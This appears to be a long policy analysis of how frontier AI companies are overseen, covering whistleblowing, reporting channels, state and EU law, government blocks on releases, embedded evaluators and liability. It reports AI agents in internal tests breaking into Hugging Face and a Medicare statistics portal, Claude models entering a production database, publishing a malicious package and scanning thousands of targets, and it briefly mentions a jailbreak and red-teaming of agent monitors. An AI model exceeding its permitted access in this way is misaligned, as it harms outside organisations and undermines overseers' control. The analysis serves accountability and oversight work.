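In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after the other routes had failed.

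OpenAI has rolled back the exit terms. SB 53 now protects some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel that reaches the board, but it doesn't require that reports go to an independent body. The request about going public is the furthest from being met, because no AI-specific American law protects workers who warn the public directly.

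Even without any agreement, money can discourage dissent. An employee who leaves or loses her job normally forfeits her unvested shares, which may be worth more than several years of salary at a company whose value is rising quickly.

### Resigning, staying and signing together

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He said in a post, which drew more than 115 million views, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

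The headline of that interview calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he reported no wrongdoing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and feared that competition would push it to cut corners later. An internal channel is badly suited to this kind of objection, because there is no incident to investigate and the person is asking the company to change its strategy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He publicly replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

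Coxon gave up money by leaving, which made him easier to believe. He also gave up his access to new evidence and his say in what Anthropic does next. Hubinger kept both, but an outsider has to wonder what he would do if the company ignored him. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a senior employee say this in public and keep his job, though his case is weaker evidence of how it would treat a junior employee.

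OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also stayed at his company after raising a concern. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

When OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, Saunders and several colleagues objected that the first version did not rule out releasing a model that the company itself rated a critical danger. OpenAI responded by adding a commitment not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. But Saunders felt ignored on other matters and eventually resigned. By his account, many or all of the others who had spoken up in that discussion left too. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in 1970 that protest can weaken when leaving is easy, because the first people to leave are often those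 who would have complained the loudest.

Employees can also speak as a group, which makes it harder to single anyone out. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

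The open letter from frontier lab employees calling for the ability to pace the frontier was unusually safe to sign. The signatories included five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dario Amodei's name appeared only after the launch, perhaps so that his staff would not feel pressed to follow him. The signatories directed their request to the government and asked nothing of their employers. The letter is good evidence of what many insiders believe, but it doesn't show that they could overrule their bosses.

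Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) describes an earlier letter, from February, in which more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's limits on military use. It was a harder test because the Pentagon was negotiating with their own employers at the time, and OpenAI still made its agreement. OpenAI's staff did overrule their board in 2023, after more than 700 of them had threatened to quit.

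### How to tell whether a channel works

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging decision records by whether decisions changed after a challenge, whether warnings received written answers, and whether critics avoided being penalized. These tests also suit a reporting channel. To protect critics, the researchers would publish the fact that a challenge was made but give the challenger's name only to an independent supervisor.

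Suppose Marlpit's staff raised 40 concerns last year and the company changed six decisions as a result. An outsider should ask what the six were, because a changed decision could mean a launch delayed by a day or one cancelled. The share of written answers that arrived before the company acted is more useful than the average response time, because a reply that takes ten days can only explain a launch that happened eight days after the concern was raised.

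Penalties are the hardest to detect. Suppose eight of the 40 people left within a year, while 10% of all staff did. At that rate, Marlpit would have expected four of them to leave, and eight or more would leave by chance only about 4% of the time. That justifies an investigation but doesn't prove retaliation, because worried people may leave of their own accord. The outsider should also look at the promotions and pay of those who stayed.

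The number of concerns is a bad measure on its own. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared hospital units and found that those with better leadership and working relationships reported more medication errors. The most likely explanation was that their nurses felt safe enough to admit mistakes. If Marlpit's 40 concerns fall to ten next year, its safety may have improved, or its staff may have given up raising concerns. An observer could check by submitting a realistic test concern and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

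### Would easy stopping bring too many false alarms?

If many people can stop a run, some will stop it unnecessarily. Managers have good reason to worry about this, because delays cost money, a rival team could misuse the power, and people who hear too many false alarms start ignoring them.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what is halted. The test that OpenAI's on-call staff allowed to continue on 27 June was internal, and no customer was relying on it. If each false alarm delays work for four hours, 84 of them add up to the two weeks for which OpenAI halted reinforcement learning after the break-in. By this crude comparison, halting at every alarm would lose no more time than it saved if one halt in 84 prevented an incident like this, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. The case for halting at every alarm is much weaker for a model that hospitals use every day.

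Toyota's factories have a way to limit the disruption alarms cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the andon cord, which any worker on the line may pull without fear of punishment. In practice, pulling it first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Marlpit could likewise have every alarm summon someone immediately, and punish only people who raise an alarm they know to be false.

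OpenAI's 30-minute rule resembles this, but it depends on what counts as a false alarm. Before responders call something a false alarm, they should have to show that someone had authorised what the agents were doing. On 27 June the responders traced the strange activity to a hacking test, which could easily be taken as proof of a false alarm, but nobody had given the agents permission to use that message board.

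## Giving outsiders the power to check or block a decision

If Marlpit's executives, board and staff all want a launch to go ahead, nobody will use the company's internal vetoes and reporting channels. The hospitals that attackers might target then depend on someone outside the company to protect them. Many outsiders study frontier developers closely, but few can block their decisions.

### From reading to blocking

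The table lists the powers an outsider can have, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | Who had it in December 2026 | When they could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Anyone, for published frameworks and reports; a California state office, for summaries of the risks from internal use | Before and after release |
| Test | AISI, METR and US agencies, if the company agrees; the European Commission, by order | Often before release if the company agrees; otherwise mostly after |
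| Publish findings | AISI and METR, on terms they negotiate with the company | Before and after release |
| Demand an answer | The European Commission; state attorneys general, by subpoena | Mostly after release |
| Fine | California and the European Commission; New York from January 2027 | After a violation |
| Block | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, which used export controls in June 2026 | Mostly after release |

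The order is only approximate. A critical report published in the week of a share sale could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones, since a regulator that can't test a model has little basis for blocking it.

### What three American states can do

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

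A company must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not let officials stop a release, however alarming the documents they receive, or hold a company to a higher standard than its own framework sets. Suppose Marlpit's framework requires a filter that stops 95% of test attacks. Releasing a model with a filter that stops only 92% would break the law. But Marlpit could probably lower the requirement to 90% first, publish its reasons, and then release the same model legally.

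The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This helps explain why no American law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this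 ban.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require this. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own framework, which a reader of published documents usually can't. But companies release new models every few months, so a yearly audit will often review a decision about a model that customers no longer use.

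Anthropic supported all three laws. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such transparency rules had been right while the risks were unclear, but that governments now needed binding powers.

### What the European Union can do

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

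These powers mostly apply once a model is on the European market, because the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release. An order to withdraw a model therefore comes too late if its weights were released for download.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

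Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they release it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

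A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is more likely to count under these rules than under California's.

The Code also calls for companies to assign responsibility for severe risks, while American state laws largely leave that matter to each company. Someone must manage the risks, and the board or a similar body must oversee that work. Another executive, who should not also run research or product development, must support and monitor it. Someone must also give the board independent assurance that the whole process is adequate. This arrangement is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control. But companies may publish only a summary of the full frameworks they give the AI Office, so the regulator may know who is responsible for a model when the public does not.

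The maximum fines differ greatly. Suppose Marlpit has annual revenue of $20 billion, and skipping a required test would let it launch ten days earlier and earn an extra $200 million. A $1 million state fine alone would be too small to deter a company of this size. The European maximum would be $600 million, so skipping the test would pay only if Marlpit thought the chance of a full fine was below one in three. A court could count several violations, and a public finding of guilt would do further damage.

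### Fable 5 and the first American block

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary review of advanced AI models. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

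An earlier draft proposed a 90-day window, but the president put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the time was too short.

Ten days after the signing, the government used a different power to take two models off the market. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The law firm Steptoe says the method made the model point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

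Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and publicly known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. The Next Web relays this reply and also mentions reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped trigger the government's review.

If Anthropic was right, the directive kept a model from every customer over help that a rival's product already offered. This marginal risk argument deserves the same suspicion here as when a company uses it to justify a release. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension. No rule required officials to disclose which companies had asked them to act, even though a competitor or business partner could gain from the result.

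The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre also tested Anthropic's new safety filter. The test and the reporting address the original complaint. The promise to coordinate goes further because it gives officials influence over models that didn't exist when Anthropic made the promise.

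### A request that was hard to refuse

In the last week of June, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for a staggered release. In a memo that The Information obtained, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. About 20 organisations received access. OpenAI didn't name them or say what kinds they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

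On the day OpenAI announced the models, the government also let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

OpenAI had shown officials the model before launch, so customers didn't lose a tool they had already built into their work. In that respect, the intervention was better than the one against Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman nevertheless told staff this arrangement was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model".

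The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models to a government directive. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officials had real authority over the launch without the formal authority to approve it. A formal order would at least have named the official who issued it and the law it relied on, and OpenAI could have challenged it in court.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime" in Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports critics' warning that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government favour some companies over others. *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), CSET's notice of a July TechCrunch article on the same problem, points to a lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve models.

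The criticism came from people who agree on little else. David Sacks, who used to advise the president on AI, warned that restricting access to American models endangered the country's lead. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* adds that two evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones in cybersecurity, though AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were still some months behind. Some investors who objected to the interventions wanted clear regulation instead. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build a business around "a moving target".

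The government says it finished its voluntary framework on 1 August, but didn't publish it. A month later Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments.

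Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its exact hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and criminals would learn which attacks worry officials most. But the government can keep the tests secret and still publish the pass mark, the time limit and the rules for appeal. It is harder to justify hiding the names of 20 approved customers, except where a name would tell attackers whom to target. When Anthropic chose its partners for Project Glasswing in April, the public at least learned who many of them were.

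### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see much more than an outsider who tests a finished model. Under Anthropic's September commitment, evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the resulting models. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

Outside findings can change what a company does even when the outsiders can't compel it to act. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing these systems with deep access. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

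But OpenAI chose to let the researchers in and to act on what they found. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks such arrangements will fail when a company is less willing. In his account, supervisors inside banks get results because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator earns a fifth of what the person at the next desk earns for similar work, she'll eventually apply for that person's job. If the company or its investors pay her just as well, she has a reason to keep them happy. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

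METR attracts particular suspicion. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. Sacks, from the opposite political direction, similarly complains that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*).

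METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what companies do. It publicly disputed part of Anthropic's February risk report, and its work at OpenAI led to changes. But neither finding stopped a release or a training run, and METR had no power to stop one.

The White House has encouraged companies to go further voluntarily. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with the president in late September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

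### A supervisor who can stop things

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn the embedded evaluator into a supervisor. Like Amodei, they take bank supervision as their model, but they argue that his plan leaves out the parts that make bank supervision work. The bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows beforehand which step comes next. In the most severe steps, the supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. Supervisors rarely go that far, but because everyone knows they can, the milder steps they use constantly get results.

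At an AI company, a concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could halt only the actions on a short, published list:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing

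The last item would have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face only if the supervisor had known that they could get out.

All the participating companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. Suppose Marlpit and four rivals each contribute $20 million a year. If Marlpit stops paying because it dislikes a decision, the supervisors lose a fifth of their budget, whereas evaluators that Marlpit paid directly would lose all of theirs.

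Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking whether such a supervisor is independent by asking who can fire her and who pays her pension. They also want limits on her power. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and companies would have a right to a fast appeal. The supervisor's staff would have to wait before going to work for a developer.

The arrangement could begin as a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house, which inspected members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. But a company that faces a stop on work worth billions may withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need a law. They also want the stopping power to take effect only once a set number of companies have signed,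 so that the first company to sign isn't bound alone.

The independent body doesn't exist yet, and bank supervision has a mixed record. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The American aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record when they decide not to act, and why, so that someone can review those decisions too.

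A supervisor also needs enough time. The paper proposes publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If Marlpit finishes a model every 30 days and its one review team needs 40 days for each, the team will complete nine reviews in a year while Marlpit builds 12 models. Marlpit must hire more reviewers, slow down, or release three models that nobody has finished checking. These figures can reveal a backlog, but they can't show that a model is safe, because a fast review may not be a good one.

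### Letting the government block

In June Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. In November he extended the idea to training and internal deployment, the stage at which OpenAI's agents did their damage. He wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process" and so "avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and to leave companies' existing liability in place.

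Lifland supports giving outsiders the power to block decisions, but he doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He still prefers such judgements to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He would rather slow AI down by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than "unacceptable risk", although a cap would also slow harmless research.

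Karpf objects to letting Amodei shape the rules at all. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but observes that it wasn't strong enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also notes that Anthropic asks the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would burden its rivals more. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he favours "the adversarial force of government regulation", with penalties harsh enough that companies would slow down to avoid them.

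Karpf is right that a company shouldn't write its own rules, but a rule can help Anthropic and still be good. Mandatory testing should be judged by whether it catches dangerous models. A better test of Anthropic's motives is whether it also supports rules that would hurt it, such as one giving outsiders the power to halt its training runs. Amodei's November proposal includes that power, though supporting it carries little risk for him until Congress is close to passing it.

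Critics on the right also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheaper copies. The worry has some basis, because a fixed testing cost is a heavier burden on small companies. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Exempting small companies would remove that burden, but it could leave dangerous models untested, since a small company can build one. It would be better to pay for the tests with public money.

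Government can also abuse this power. Allen cites the administration's retaliation against Anthropic in the dispute over military use. An official who can block a release on safety grounds could threaten to do so for political reasons, and the company might give in without anyone hearing about it. The process could also become a formality. Hendrix reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in September against "checkbox certification" in place of real oversight.

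A good procedure can limit these dangers, and an important part of it is the rule for what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Suppose Marlpit submits a model for a 30-day review and receives no decision in that time. Treating silence as refusal would let an official block the launch without giving a reason, while treating it as approval would let dangerous models through when the office is understaffed. For a hosted model, silence should probably mean approval, because the regulator can still order Marlpit to withdraw it. For downloadable weights, silence should mean refusal, with a right to go quickly to court, because no later order can undo the release.

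Marlpit will appeal against a refusal because it loses money every day the refusal stands, but nobody has the same reason to appeal against an approval. The hospitals may not even know that a review took place. If only companies can appeal, a regulator will learn that refusals bring lawsuits and approvals bring none, and it will gradually approve more. Giving hospitals, or a public advocate acting for them, the right to see a summary of the reasons and challenge an approval would partly offset that pressure.

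## Settling who bears the harm and who pays for it

A hospital that had no way to stop Marlpit's release may still be able to make Marlpit pay for the damage. The prospect of paying could also make Marlpit more careful beforehand. Both effects are weak now, because many of the people a frontier model can hurt have no realistic claim, and the largest harms would cost more than any developer could pay.

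### Who can be hurt

| Who | Which decisions can hurt them | Do they have a say? | Does anyone tell them? | Can they recover a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Releasing a model, loosening a filter, withdrawing a model they rely on | They can refuse the terms but not change them | Yes, in documents that few people read | Sometimes for injury; the terms limit other losses |
| Firms and agencies that never dealt with the developer | Training, internal tests, release | No | Afterwards, if the developer notices | Only if they can trace the harm and, usually, prove fault |
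| The wider public | Starting a training run, publishing weights | Only by voting | Through published reports | Rarely, because each loss is small or the total is too large for anyone to pay |
| People denied a benefit | Delaying or withholding a model, making a filter too strict | No | Seldom | Almost never |

People denied a benefit are easy to forget. If a withheld model would have helped a drug company find a treatment six months sooner, the patients who die in those six months never learn that a decision at Marlpit affected them. People can sue a developer over what it releases but hardly ever over what it withholds, because nobody has a legal right to a product that a company chose not to sell. This gives the developer a reason to be cautious, while the potential revenue from a launch gives it a reason to hurry, and the two pressures may not balance.

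Firms and agencies that never dealt with the developer bear risk from its model and gain nothing from it in return. In 2026, models that were still in training or testing harmed several of them.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It took both public and non-public data from the site, after first trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency.

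The direct harm was small. The portal holds mostly aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, still had to investigate, and the government began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, both at taxpayers' expense.

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed it. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old training and test runs, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The government took the remaining 14 days to confirm the flaw, pass the news upwards and announce it.

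The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also faulted the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but not for an incident like this. The delay mattered even though the agent took little of value, because anyone else could have used the same security hole at any time in the 83 days before OpenAI's email.

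OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised an Australian task force and credits to help with government work, from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). This response had some value, but OpenAI decided what to offer. The credits also presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value if the government spends them on OpenAI's products.

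The government had said it would pursue criminal charges if it could. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime that requires intention or knowledge. On his account, an agent is not a legal person and can't have intention or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to attribute them to the company, which is very hard if the company neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that by November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

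Australia plans to legislate in 2027. A new regulator could then penalise an AI company that fails to notify the government quickly of such an incident, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Penalties would address delays like OpenAI's 29 days of silence, but not the 54 days when it hadn't looked for a problem and so had nothing to report.

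### The companies that Claude entered

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner built. The partner's test environment was meant to be sealed, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In the first three incidents, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one Claude model got into an organisation's production database, which holds the data for its live operations. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

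The victims depended on Anthropic to look for the incidents. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and announced three incidents a week later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The victim of the January incident therefore did not hear about it for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious, and said it had notified all affected parties.

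It's not obvious who counts as affected. A scan usually damages nothing, but someone who spots one may spend time checking for a break-in. If all 9,000 targets belonged to different owners and each spent an hour checking, at $100 an hour, the scan would have cost them $900,000 in total. No single owner would hire a lawyer over $100, so the developer would pay nothing unless the owners could sue together or a public body sued for them.

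The fault is hard to divide too. The partner's environment had the configuration mistake, but Anthropic chose to run its models there without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A victim could sue either company and leave the two to argue about their shares, which is better for the victim than having to work out who configured what.

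### What a victim has to prove

A stranger who wants compensation in an American court usually has to prove negligence. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused a loss the law recognises.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

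*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose Marlpit could cut its test agents off from the internet for $50,000, and that without this step there is a 1% chance that an agent does $20 million of damage to a hospital. The expected harm is $200,000, so Marlpit is negligent if it doesn't spend the $50,000.

A real court would struggle to find *P*, because there is little history to estimate it from. The hospital would also face other obstacles:

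- If a criminal used Marlpit's model to attack it, Marlpit will say that the criminal caused the harm. A court can still hold Marlpit responsible if the crime was foreseeable, but the argument adds cost and doubt.
- American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged.
- The hospital may never learn which model the attacker used, because the logs belong to the developer.

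The Medicare and Claude cases would be easier in one respect, because no criminal came between the model and the victim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a developer can prevent such break-ins simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would be a very small *B*, though it would also rule out tests that need real websites.

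Anthropic's admission of an operational failure would help a claimant. Companies therefore have a reason to say little about their mistakes, since a public explanation gives victims evidence against them. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for developers who report incidents promptly, modelled on an existing rule that limits how the government can use what a hacked company tells its cyber agencies. Such protection makes sense against regulators, but if it also blocked victims' claims, victims would go uncompensated so that companies would be more open.

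Product liability is easier on victims than negligence because they must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its answers.

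The European Union has settled the question in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and the loss of data they didn't use professionally. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company stays responsible after the sale for faults it can still control, such as a missing security update. For a hosted model, that could cover a filter the developer loosened or failed to repair.

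The directive would still have done little for the victims in the two cases. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital can't, though a patient injured because of an attack might. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which probably rules out claims over an unreleased model in an internal test.

### The suits by state attorneys general

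A public official can sue even when no individual victim would. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

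According to Bot Mutiny, the Texas suit relies on consumer protection and children's online safety laws and names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that the company misled the public, without tracing a particular injury to a particular answer, which is the hardest part of a private case. But any penalty may go to the state instead of the families, and a win would do little for people who never used ChatGPT or who, like the staff at Services Australia, had not relied on an advertisement saying that OpenAI's agents were safe.

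Such suits also add to companies' legal reasons to promise less, because making an advertisement vaguer is much cheaper than making a filter better.

### How contracts and insurers move the loss

The developer writes the contract with its customers. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

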